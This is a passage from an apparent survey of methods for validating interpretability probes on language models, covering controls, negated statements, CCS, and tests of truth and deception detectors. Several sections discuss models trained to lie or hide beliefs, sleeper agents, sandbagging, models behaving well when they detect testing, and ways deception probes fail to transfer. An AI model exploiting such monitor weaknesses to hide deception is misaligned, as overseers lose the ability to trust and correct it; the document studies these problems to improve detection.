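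The sentiment result is less damning than the salmon result. The salmon's brain held no information about the photographs, so that finding was a fluke. A random network does hold information about the review, because it turns different words into different activations. With labeled examples, a probe can presumably learn which activations go with words like "awful". Its success on new reviews is a real finding about decodable information, and M3 holds for that magnitude, but this success doesn't show that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

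Which weights are randomized determines what the control tests. Randomizing the whole network tests whether training made the property easier to decode, while randomizing everything except the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything to them. A researcher who wants to credit a particular layer with a representation of geography needs the second, stricter comparison.

A failure to beat the random networks is also hard to interpret. With 20 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network passes at the usual 5% level only if it beats all 20. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, and a researcher who tests them all and divides the 5% among them to correct for multiple tests needs at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass. The result also depends on how much data the probes are trained on. Hewitt and Liang report a study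 by Zhang and Bowman in which an untrained network almost equaled trained ones at part-of-speech tagging, but the trained networks did clearly better when the probes had fewer training examples.

Méloux and colleagues call their test "a very low bar for interpretability." They think the deeper problem is that the data often fit more than one explanation. Many probes can fit the same examples equally well but disagree about new ones, as Klein's probes for restaurant reviews did. This would explain why results change with small choices of method, why they often fail on new data and why false discoveries are common.

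One proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how she will measure its errors. For a probe, the questions are about which labels go with which activations, the form is a linear classifier and the error is how badly it misclassifies. The task is "identifiable" if a single explanation has the lowest expected error. She then reports the range of explanations that the data allow, as she would report a confidence interval in a clinical trial.

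Reporting that range would be better than reporting one set of weights, but a uniquely identified probe can still be invalid. With unlimited data, there may well be one best linear classifier for "true" and "false" on statements without negation, and it could fail on negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly". The proposal helps most if it makes the researcher notice that her questions covered only statements without negation.

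### Networks built to have a known state

A broken probe that always gave the same score would pass every test with random labels or untrained networks, because it would never detect anything. Researchers therefore also need a positive control, a network known to have the state, to check that the probe can detect it.

The clearest cases are networks compiled from a program. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If the program counts the opening brackets in a string, the researcher knows what the count should be at every token and which entries of the activation store it. She can then check whether a probe for the count finds those entries or something correlated with the count, such as the length of the string. She could also write a program that stores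 a value and never uses it, to test whether a method meant to detect use wrongly reports that the value is used. For such a network, the explanation that M3 requires is complete from the input to the score.

The programs compiled into these networks are short, and the compiled networks store their values in separate places, which training does not require a network to do. Nobody knows how to write a program for a belief, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France.

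Training can produce states closer to the ones that matter, but experimenters know these states less well. For example, MacDiarmid and colleagues used sleeper agents in their test, and Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to deny what they believed. In both cases, the experimenters know what they trained the model to do, but they have to infer the state behind the behavior.

Another control is to train a network on data where a property can't help with the task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy did this by giving every training example the same value of the property. Probes could still learn to predict the property, so a high probe score doesn't show that the network needs it for the task.

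### A reasoner in a world with known answers

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) studies a small network in an artificial world with a fixed set of entities and relations, where the answer to every question is known. Each question names an entity and a chain of relations, such as "the teacher of the brother of Ann", and the answer is the entity at the end of the chain. The network is a recurrent-depth transformer, which runs the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. Training starts with short chains and moves to longer ones when accuracy on unseen questions exceeds 95%.

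Lam-Muir trained one version on strings of symbols and another on English-like sentences. The symbol version needed 70 rounds of training to learn chains of three relations, and the sentence version needed 13,055. The sentence version then learned chains of four in 8 more rounds, although it had never answered more than 3 of 40 questions about them correctly during the previous 13,055. One explanation is that something useful had been developing inside the network while its answers were still wrong.

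To look for it, Lam-Muir trained linear probes to predict the correct answer, out of 40 possible ones, from questions that the network couldn't yet answer. The held-out accuracies were low, but he compared them with several baselines:

| | Symbols | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Probe on an untrained copy | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Prediction from answer frequencies alone | 4.6% | 4.8% |
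| Uniform guessing | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The result for symbols is convincing because it is more than double every baseline, and none of 1,000 probes trained on shuffled labels did as well. The result for sentences is much weaker than a comparison with guessing or the untrained copy would suggest, because a predictor based only on how common each answer is reaches 4.8%. The small p-value of 0.013 comes from a comparison with probes trained on shuffled labels, which averaged 2.9%. Lam-Muir describes the information as weak and uneven, since the probe got only 21 of the 40 answers right at least once with symbols, and 16 with sentences. He doesn't claim that the network used this information.

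The setting has exact labels, and Lam-Muir could verify that no test question had appeared in training. But he knows in advance only the answers, not how the network computes them, so the setting is a better positive control for the labels than for the network's state.

Lam-Muir argues that training a probe at many points during the long stage and plotting its accuracy would have produced a curve that was invalid by design. The probe was meant to study only questions that the network couldn't yet answer, so a question dropped out as soon as the network got it right. The curve was supposed to track the network's progress, but that progress would itself have changed the set of questions between the beginning and the end.

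For example, suppose a probe is right on 15% of 40 easy questions and 5% of 60 hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 9%. Then the network learns to answer the easy questions, and they drop out. The probe's accuracy falls to 5%, which makes it look as if the network is losing information, although nothing inside it has changed for the hard questions.

A fixed set of questions would avoid the problem, so Lam-Muir checked whether one existed before recording any activations for the curve. The set needed at least two questions for each of the 40 answers, and all of them had to stay unanswered throughout the period studied. He looked at 136 places in training and found no such set, even when the period was only two consecutive checkpoints. Over the whole stage, no question qualified. He had ruled out workarounds in advance, such as smoothing the curve or relaxing the requirement, because they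 would have produced a number without answering the original question. He reports the outcome as "not cleanly evaluable", which does not mean that nothing developed.

The argument would apply to a researcher who tracks a truth probe's accuracy across checkpoints using only the statements the model still gets wrong, or who compares versions of a deception probe using only the lies that earlier monitoring missed. It doesn't apply if the researcher tests the same statements at every checkpoint.

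In another analysis that returned no result, Lam-Muir ran a positive control to show that the procedure could give one when its conditions held. Without that control, a reader couldn't have told whether suitable data were lacking or the procedure was faulty.

### How far such calibration carries over

A thermometer calibrated in ice and boiling water can then measure the temperature of a bath. A probe usually can't move from one network to another, because its weights fit the activations of one network. In another network, the same entry of an activation may mean something quite different, or the activations may have a different length. A researcher who uses a compiled network is therefore calibrating her method of making probes. She still has to make a new probe for the model she cares about, with new labels, and this can introduce new errors.

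An exception is a model and a further-trained version of it, whose activations may be similar enough for one probe to work on both. Even then, the probe may not transfer well, since Cooney and colleagues' detectors carried over poorly from prompted lies to trained ones.

Success on known states is also weak evidence because there are never many of them. Even if the 13 models trained to deny a belief had been a random sample of models with hidden beliefs, success on all 13 would have justified 95% confidence only that the detector works on more than about 79% of such models. The sample wasn't random, because the experimenters chose beliefs that were easy to train and verify. A model that came to deceive people by itself might store what it knows differently.

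Failing a test of this kind is usually more informative than passing it. If a method can't find a bracket count in a network where the count is stored in a known place, researchers have little reason to trust it to detect beliefs. They should still check that the failure isn't specific to the test. A linear probe may miss a value that the compiler stored in a nonlinear form, and training a model to deny a belief may weaken the belief as well as hide it.

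Calibration probably carries over best when it closely resembles the probe's final use, even if it is less certain. For an auditor, a handful of models of the same family and size as the one she monitors, trained by different teams to hide different things, would be more useful than a hundred compiled networks. She would know less about the state of each model, but her probe's failures on them would be more like those that could occur on the model she has to judge.

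## Repeating the measurement with new data and new probes

An auditor will apply a probe to conversations unlike any that researchers used to train or calibrate it. The probe may fail on them even if it has never made an error before, because the correlation it learned may hold only in its training data. Researchers can check for this problem in advance by repeating the measurement with new examples, retrained probes and different methods.

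### Two properties that always agree

Suppose one entry of a model's activation depends on whether a statement is true, and another depends on whether people believe it. A researcher trains a truth probe on statements where the true ones are all widely believed and the false ones are all widely rejected. A probe that reads only the first entry scores 100%, and so does one that reads only the second. She can't tell the two probes apart by testing them on held-out statements of the same kind, however many she collects.

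Now she collects statements in which truth and popularity vary independently, so that all four combinations are equally common:

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Truth probe | Popularity probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | Right | Right |
| Penguins can fly | No | No | Right | Right |
| Bananas are berries | Yes | No | Right | Wrong |
| Bats are blind | No | Yes | Right | Wrong |

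The two probes now agree only half the time. The truth probe still scores 100%, while the popularity probe falls to 50%, which is no better than chance. If truth and popularity had coincided in 90% of the new statements, the popularity probe would have scored 90%, and she might have been satisfied with it.

Truth and popularity predict the training labels equally well, but the probe comes to rely mostly on popularity if popularity makes a bigger difference to the activations. Suppose the truth entry is 1 or −1 and the popularity entry is 3 or −3. Because the two agree throughout the training data, every example is (1, 3) or (−1, −3). If the weights start at zero, each training step moves them along the line through these two points, so they end up in the ratio 1 to 3, for example at 0.1 and 0.3. "Bananas are berries" has the activation (1, −3), which gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the probe classifies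 this true statement as false.

Which property a reading reflects can matter a great deal. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons makes the Spanish translation masculine. If the neuron responds to the word "doctor", the model is assigning gender by profession, which is a bias. If it responds to the mention of a man, the model is only translating the gender given in the sentence. Sentences like those in the training text can't distinguish the two cases, because they mention a man exactly when they mention a doctor.

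### Measurement stability

A researcher usually doesn't know which properties have coincided in her data, but she can look for signs of trouble by training the probe again. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, turns this into a formal requirement called measurement stability. She considers all the versions of an instrument that follow the same training procedure and aim at the same quantity, but differ in choices that predictive accuracy doesn't settle. The measurement is stable if, for any two such versions m₁ and m₂, any observation o, and any context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning,

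m₁(φ₁(o), c) ≈ m₂(φ₂(o), c)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the features that each version extracts from the observation. These can differ, just as one thermometer uses the expansion of mercury and another uses electrical resistance, as long as the readings agree after any conversion between scales.

Neither equal accuracy nor calibration guarantees stability. Two probes that each classify about 70% of statements correctly may make the same mistakes and always agree, or make mistakes on different statements and agree on only about 40%. A probe is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of true statements, so that 80% of the statements it scores 0.8 are true. If half of all statements are true, a probe that scores every statement 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that scores every true statement 1 and every false statement 0. Robustness is closer to stability, but a robustness test changes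 the inputs to one trained probe, while a stability test compares different probes on the same inputs.

To show that this can happen with real data, Žliobaitė used readings from the chemical sensors of an air-quality monitor. She trained two linear models to infer the temperature from different but overlapping sets of sensors, and tested both on a later period. Their average errors were similar, their uncertainty estimates were about equally good, and adding noise to the sensor readings harmed both models to a similar degree. But the gap between their temperature estimates changed systematically with the temperature, which random errors would not explain. She counts this as a failure of stability.

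The gap was at most about half a degree. Because the definition uses ≈, the researcher has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. That depends on what the measurement is for, since half a degree matters to a doctor checking for a fever but not to someone choosing a coat.

Žliobaitė argues that when two acceptable versions of a procedure disagree, we can't call one valid and the other invalid, because the procedure doesn't determine what they measure. This is right if the disagreement is our only evidence. With more evidence, we can sometimes choose. For example, testing two probes on popular but false statements like "Bats are blind" would show which one follows truth and which follows popularity.

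Stable probes can also all be wrong. If popularity affects the activations more, a researcher could retrain her probe a hundred times on the original statements and get a hundred probes that track popularity and agree with one another. Žliobaitė accepts that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. She advises training several versions, reporting their disagreement alongside their accuracy, and giving up a little accuracy for more agreement. She adds that unstable models can still be useful for prediction or for ranking cases, as long as nobody treats their outputs as measurements.

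### Convergent and discriminant validity

Retrained probes usually share labels, so they may also share faults. Psychologists who design tests look for two other kinds of evidence. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with different methods of measuring the same property. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't respond to related properties it isn't meant to measure. For example, an anxiety questionnaire should agree with clinical interviews about who is anxious, and shouldn't give high scores to people who are merely tired.

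For a lie probe, convergent evidence could come from a detector that doesn't use activations, such as one based on the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions. Discriminant evidence could come from fiction or role-play, where a model writes false sentences without necessarily lying. Both kinds of evidence are necessary. Two detectors might agree only because both respond to role-play, while a broken probe that always outputs 0.5 wouldn't respond to role-play but also wouldn't agree with any working detector.

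*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found a clear failure of discriminant validity. Its linear probes were trained to detect deception on examples in which a prompt told the model to deceive. The experiment distinguished examples with verified deception from those without it, and the unverified examples contaminated 29% to 41% of the labels. A probe for deception itself should do worse on the unverified examples. AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one, was 1.000 for verified examples and 0.998 for unverified ones in a model with 27 billion parameters, and 0.998 and 0.999 in a model with 4 billion.

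Some of the unverified examples may have been deceptive anyway, but it is unlikely that nearly all were. The paper concludes that the probe detects the model's state under a deceptive prompt, whether or not the deception succeeds. An auditor could use such a probe to find suspicious prompts, but not to find a model that deceives people without being told to.

### Two methods that failed on negated statements

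A change of wording can quickly expose a problem with a belief probe. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two probing methods on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta. One learns from labeled statements, and the other needs no labels.

In the first example, Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions, and trained small neural networks to predict which were true. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, so they were already checking whether it worked on new data. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method and added a seventh set of statements, about capitals. The best of their ten probes for each subject and layer scored between 69% and 97%.

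Then they made new test sets by negating statements from two of the subjects. "The earth orbits the sun", for instance, became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover the three layers they tested:

| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after training on negations from the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

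A probe that was 82% accurate on the original facts and ignored the word "not" would give each negated fact the same score as the original, so it would be right about only 18% of them. The probes that scored below 50% did better than that but worse than guessing, which suggests that they partly ignored the negation. The probes in the last row were also trained on the original version of every negated statement in the test, and they still did only slightly better than chance.

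The second method was Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, from Burns and colleagues. It uses pairs of contradictory statements, on the assumption that a model that represents one as true will represent the other as false. Let p₊ be the probe's score for "The earth is flat" and p₋ its score for "The earth is not flat". Training tries to minimize the average of this penalty over all the pairs:

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

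The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from scoring everything 0.5, which would give a loss of 0.25. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, but scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the scores toward 0 and 1 however confident the model is, so CCS could at best show what a model believes, not how strongly.

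Truth doesn't appear in this formula. A probe that gives 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it has a penalty of zero. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by normalizing the activations of the two kinds of statement separately, but this failed on Levinstein and Herrmann's data. At the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for statements without negation and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of each kind were true. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. It can't fall below 50%, because CCS doesn't determine whether a high score means true or false, and researchers choose whichever fits better.

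Burns and colleagues had often reported accuracies above 80%, but their data included longer texts, such as film reviews. They had also tested only one model with the same general design as LLaMA, where accuracy was 62.1%. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. CCS worked in some conditions, but researchers could not tell from the penalty alone whether it was working in new ones.

### Why better data may not be enough

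Levinstein and Herrmann also give reasons to expect trouble even with better data. Researchers can label only settled statements as true or false, and in those statements other properties often coincide with truth. They can't label "France is hexagonal" or a disputed claim about the minimum wage. But a probe would be most useful for disputed claims, where nobody can check its answers.

CCS doesn't need labels, but many properties besides truth satisfy its consistency requirement. For example, a conspiracy theorist with an opinion about everything accepts exactly one statement from every contradictory pair, so a probe that followed his opinions would have as low a penalty as one that followed the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann make the point more generally. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1. A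 probe could assign the first probability to the original statement and the second to its negation, and the pair would satisfy the requirement.

A third problem is that a probe can always be right and still extract answers that the model never acts on. Suppose an investor has an uncle who is always wrong about stock prices. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing his predictions. Although her forecasts depend entirely on what he thinks, he doesn't believe them, and he keeps buying stocks based on his own predictions. Likewise, such answers from a probe depend on the model's internal state but aren't what the model thinks.

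None of this shows that language models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that tracking the truth might be a good way to predict words, so they reject the claim that a system trained to predict the next word can't track the truth.

### Four standards for a belief representation

A year later, the same two philosophers proposed the four requirements for belief discussed earlier: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The failures of the two methods help explain why Herrmann and Levinstein require all four.

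The accuracy requirement applies only to questions the model should be able to answer. They compare the researcher to someone interpreting an unknown language, who assumes that the speaker is right about whether it is raining but doesn't assume the same about monetary policy. They ask for true beliefs rather than merely reasonable ones because true beliefs would help explain why the model succeeds at its tasks. Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes for accuracy alone, and tests on negated statements showed that this wasn't enough.

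Coherence means that scores should be consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "The dog is to the left of the cup". A researcher can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the scores for the two possibilities should add up to 1. CCS trained its probe using only a limited form of coherence, which a detector for the word "not" could satisfy.

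Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a pragmatic requirement, because what counts as uniform depends on the available methods. They also mention weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction of truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Uniformity isn't sufficient, since a detector for the word "not" works equally well in every subject.

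A model uses a representation if its output depends on that representation. Researchers have to test this by intervening on the activations.

Under the coherence and uniformity standards, some changes should leave a probe's score unchanged and others should reverse it, so researchers who repeat a measurement know which results to test for. Herrmann and Levinstein don't define how well a probe must do to meet any of the four standards, so a researcher who needs a yes or no answer has to choose a threshold and defend it.

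### Truth and deception probes since then

Later research suggests why the early probes failed on negations. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) summarize work by Bürger and colleagues, who concluded that language models track truth along two directions. One is a general truth direction that also works for new topics. The other is sensitive to whether a statement is affirmative or negated. If this second direction reverses for negated statements, both directions give the same result on all affirmative ones, just as truth and popularity coincided in the first example. A probe trained only on affirmative statements would use both directions, which would then give opposite results on negated statements.

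Training on both kinds of statement can separate these two directions. But in tests from 2026, probes also confused other properties with truth or lying, including role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* had three language models adopt personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers, which people then reviewed. Many of the eight earlier probes it tested failed, particularly at telling correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona prompt. This comparison is stricter because a probe can't succeed just by recognizing the persona, as it could if every false answer came from a conspiracy theorist and every true one from the ordinary assistant.

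A probe that tracks the persona's beliefs may be a good measure of those beliefs, but a user who reads its score as a measure of truth will get the wrong answer whenever the persona is mistaken.

Even perfect transfer to new subjects can be misleading. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on others, such as science, using a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Every combination gave a perfect AUROC of 1.0. However, the lies on every subject followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the template. Changing the subject couldn't rule this out. As a stricter test, the paper suggests training the probe on one format of deception and testing it on another.

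*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a separate probe for each of four language models, then tests each probe on types of lie that were missing from its training. A reply counts as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Suitable data are hard to find, though. Only the Llama model had examples of all three additional types of lie.

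When a probe fails to transfer, the activations may still contain a direction that would have worked. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for such a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They split its activations on the training data into principal components, the independent directions along which the activations vary most. Probes restricted to a small, well-chosen set of these components did almost as well on three new deception datasets as probes trained directly on those datasets.

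A language model chose the components by reading the examples that scored highest and lowest on each one and judging whether the contrast looked like a general form of deception. On a dataset about insider trading, this method closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary transferred probe and one trained on the new data. On a dataset about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, it closed only 25%. For example, if the transferred probe scored 0.60 and the probe trained on the new data scored 0.90, the method would raise the score to about 0.83 for insider trading and 0.68 for sandbagging.

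Yoo and Skapars report that the components with the most weight in the original probes seemed to encode superficial features of the training source. We should expect this if training favors whatever makes the biggest difference to the activations. The result is encouraging, but the difference between 78% and 25% means a researcher can't assume the method will work on a third kind of deception.

### Repeating the test on other models

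Cooney and colleagues repeated the measurement across 31 language models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model needed its own probe, so they were testing whether the method transferred, not whether a particular probe did. When prompts told the models to lie, all four types of detector did better on more capable models. The results were much worse for models trained to lie.

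Cooney and colleagues also reran an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They found a discrepancy in the published code that set the alarm threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. Retraining the probe with the same code would not have exposed this. They also cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which probes of the same type performed poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

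A probe may be valid even if it fails to transfer to new data, because the new labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. By their definition, a model that has only learned to give a false answer isn't lying, so a probe that doesn't flag the answer as a lie may be correct.

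Cooney and colleagues point out that testing detectors is circular, because researchers can't verify a hidden belief without already having some way to detect it. They could test detectors only on lies they could identify another way, in their case by reading the model's written reasoning. If some models also keep their beliefs out of their reasoning, tests of this kind will miss them. The circularity also favors detectors that read the reasoning, so the high accuracy of one such detector in their study (0.82) is weaker evidence than it seems.

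### Whether probes need behavioral tests

Friedman and Duede think methods like probing, unless grounded in behavior, are too fragile to answer the most important questions about language models. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Accepting something means treating it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and consistently plan and argue her whole case on that basis, while privately doubting it.

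An acceptance could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards without being a belief, since it can be accurate and fairly coherent, occur across subjects and guide what someone does. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptances depend on what is at stake. The lawyer would stop treating her client as innocent if he asked to borrow her car. The sentences labeled true or false that are used to train a probe don't include such changes, so Friedman and Duede call current techniques far too coarse to distinguish acceptances from beliefs.

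They support their case with a story from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish produce electric fields to find their way in the dark, and change them to avoid interfering with one another. Researchers had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realized that prey produce narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. Without observing the behavior, they wouldn't have known what to look for inside the fish.

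Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Held-out statements of the original kind can't test whether the probe from the first example tracks truth, since a probe that tracked popularity would pass every time. If the researcher instead draws 20 statements in which truth and popularity vary independently, a popularity probe has only about one chance in 5,000 of getting 18 or more right.

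In reply, defenders of probes can first point out that language models offer less behavior to study than animals do. Herrmann and Levinstein note that economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers have complete access to a model's activations, which nobody has for a person's brain. Lee and colleagues add that two models can behave identically while one reasons soundly and the other relies on a shortcut that will fail later.

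This reply is strongest for deception. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested, and people want deception probes largely because behavior can mislead them. Behavioral signs can also fail on new data in the same way as probes. Friedman and Duede suggest giving extra scrutiny to text that reads more like a story, because hallucinated answers tend to read that way. But readers who followed this advice would scrutinize a careful history of a shipwreck more closely than a fabricated table of figures.

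Friedman and Duede's objection is more useful as advice about testing probes than as a reason to replace them. A researcher could run a belief probe while varying the evidence in a conversation and the consequences of being wrong. If the score changed with the evidence but not with the consequences, she would have some reason to think it tracked belief rather than acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing data for this is a research task of its own, but they don't claim it is impossible, and they agree that work on the internals of models is worth pursuing. They disagree with the defenders of probes mostly about which kind of evidence should come first.

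### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee and colleagues grade four families of interpretability methods against three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if the method keeps finding the same mechanism across runs and under changed conditions, and predictive if it specifies what should happen in circumstances nobody has yet examined. No family meets all three standards. Probing is the only one that gets a check mark for reproducibility, but it gets "maybe" for falsifiability and predictability.

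They don't explain the grades for probing, and the check mark seems generous by their own definition. Retraining with the same data and settings will usually give a similar probe. But their definition also covers changed conditions, and the probes that failed on negations, personas and trained lies didn't consistently detect the same thing.

The two "maybes" are easier to defend because they depend on what the researcher claims. A researcher who reports only that a probe is 95% accurate on a test set has predicted almost nothing about other data. The claim that a direction encodes truth is riskier, because it implies that adding "not" to a statement will reverse its score and that changing the subject will not. The prediction about "not" turned out to be false for Azaria and Mitchell's probes.

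## Changing the state to see whether the model uses it

New statements and retrained probes can help a researcher work out which property a probe's score tracks, but they don't show whether the language model's later layers use that information. To find out, she has to change the activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

### Removing a direction and pushing along it

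Researchers change activations in two basic ways, and both can use the probe's weights. The first is to remove the direction w, so that nothing is left of the activation along it:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Suppose h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1). Then w · h = 3 and w · w = 2, so the part of h along w is 1.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting it leaves h′ = (0.5, −0.5), and w · h′ = 0. The same procedure makes this product 0 for any activation, so the probe gives every statement the same score. If b is 0, the score for this statement falls from 0.95 to 0.50.

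The second way is to push the activation along w, which researchers call steering:

h′ = h + αw

The coefficient α sets how far the activation moves and in which direction. With α = −3, the activation (2, 1) becomes (−1, −2), and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.05.

In both cases, the score changes as a matter of arithmetic, so the evidence about the model comes from how the later layers respond to the altered activation. If the model becomes less likely to say that Paris is the capital of France, the edit has changed something those layers depend on. If the output stays the same, they may not be using the direction.

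The later layers may also be getting the same information from somewhere else. Suppose a true statement has the activation h = (2, 1) and a false one has h = (−1, 0). A probe with weights w = (1, 1) separates them, because w · h is 3 for the first and −1 for the second. Removing the w direction leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which the probe can't tell apart because w · h is now 0 for both. But a second probe with weights (1, −1) gives 1 and −1, so it still separates them, and the later layers could do the same.

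Researchers can deal with this by training another probe on what is left, removing its direction too, and repeating until no linear probe beats guessing. In this example, the second removal turns both activations into (0, 0), which erases everything else they contained. Real activations have thousands of entries, so less is lost, but researchers still need a comparison, such as removing an equal number of random directions.

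### Accuracy and importance

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether accurate probes pick out information that a model uses. They trained probes on BERT for properties such as part of speech and phrase boundaries. Then they used repeated removal to erase each property and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well probes decoded a property and how much removing it harmed BERT's predictions, so a probe's accuracy does not show how important a property is to the model. Probes decoded phrase boundaries well, but removing that information hardly affected the predictions, while removing parts of speech did serious damage. The comparison with random directions was essential because removing a property with many categories can take out hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions, and losing that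 many would harm the model whatever they contained.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from neuroscience. Researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorized the object.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

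A probe can also fail to find information that a network does use. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board, one playing black and the other white. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

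Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, while nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong on only about 2%. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board. The transformer's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, so it was using information that the linear probes had largely missed.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to show whether each square held a piece belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes got nearly every square right with these labels, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions also changed the predicted moves.

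The labels mattered so much because the transformer predicts moves for both players. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 when a square holds a piece of the player about to move, and −1 when it holds an opponent's piece. On black's turns, 1 means a black piece, and on white's turns it means a white one. A linear probe for "black" that relied on this entry would be right on one player's turns and wrong on the other's. The color depends on both the entry and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't compute it from those two values, for the same reason that no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

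The first linear probes therefore tested for the wrong variable. Researchers who relied on them alone might have concluded that the network didn't represent the board linearly. The 2022 interventions showed that the network used its representation of the board, but not which labels would let a linear probe read the board. To find those labels, someone had to guess that a network playing both sides might keep track of "mine" and "yours".

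### Tests for a representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Jacqueline Harding gives a test for each of her three conditions on representation: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. She takes these conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science, where researchers appeal to representations to explain why a system succeeds or fails.

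A probe is enough to test for information. A layer passes if some probe's average error on held-out examples is below a chosen threshold.

To test whether the model uses the information about a property, the researcher reduces that information, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and checks whether the model's output gets worse. She can't easily tell whether she has reduced the right information, because nobody knows how the later layers read it. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the ways those layers might read it. A proper removal must make every plausible, successful probe less certain. Removing (1, 1) in the earlier example would fail this requirement, because the second probe could still separate true from false. Nobody can check every possible probe, so Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample.

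Leaving everything else unchanged is just as difficult. BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us." Suppose a researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. BERT may have been using that information, or the edit may also have scrambled the information about grammatical structure, leaving BERT unable to tell whether the subject was the man or the children. To guard against this, Harding proposes training probes for other properties and requiring their predictions to stay almost the same after the edit. She accepts that real experiments can only approximate this, which makes representation a matter of degree.

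Testing for misrepresentation requires a different intervention. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. She shifts the activation toward "noun", again leaving other properties unchanged. If she is right, BERT should become more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. This would show that the activation misrepresented the word's part of speech and that the error contributed to BERT's original classification.

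This last test is especially relevant to belief, because a model that is sincerely mistaken about when a bridge opened has a false belief rather than no belief. Removing the information could show that the answer depends on it, but only correcting it would show that the model gave the wrong date because the information was wrong.

### Reasoning steps that a model can do without

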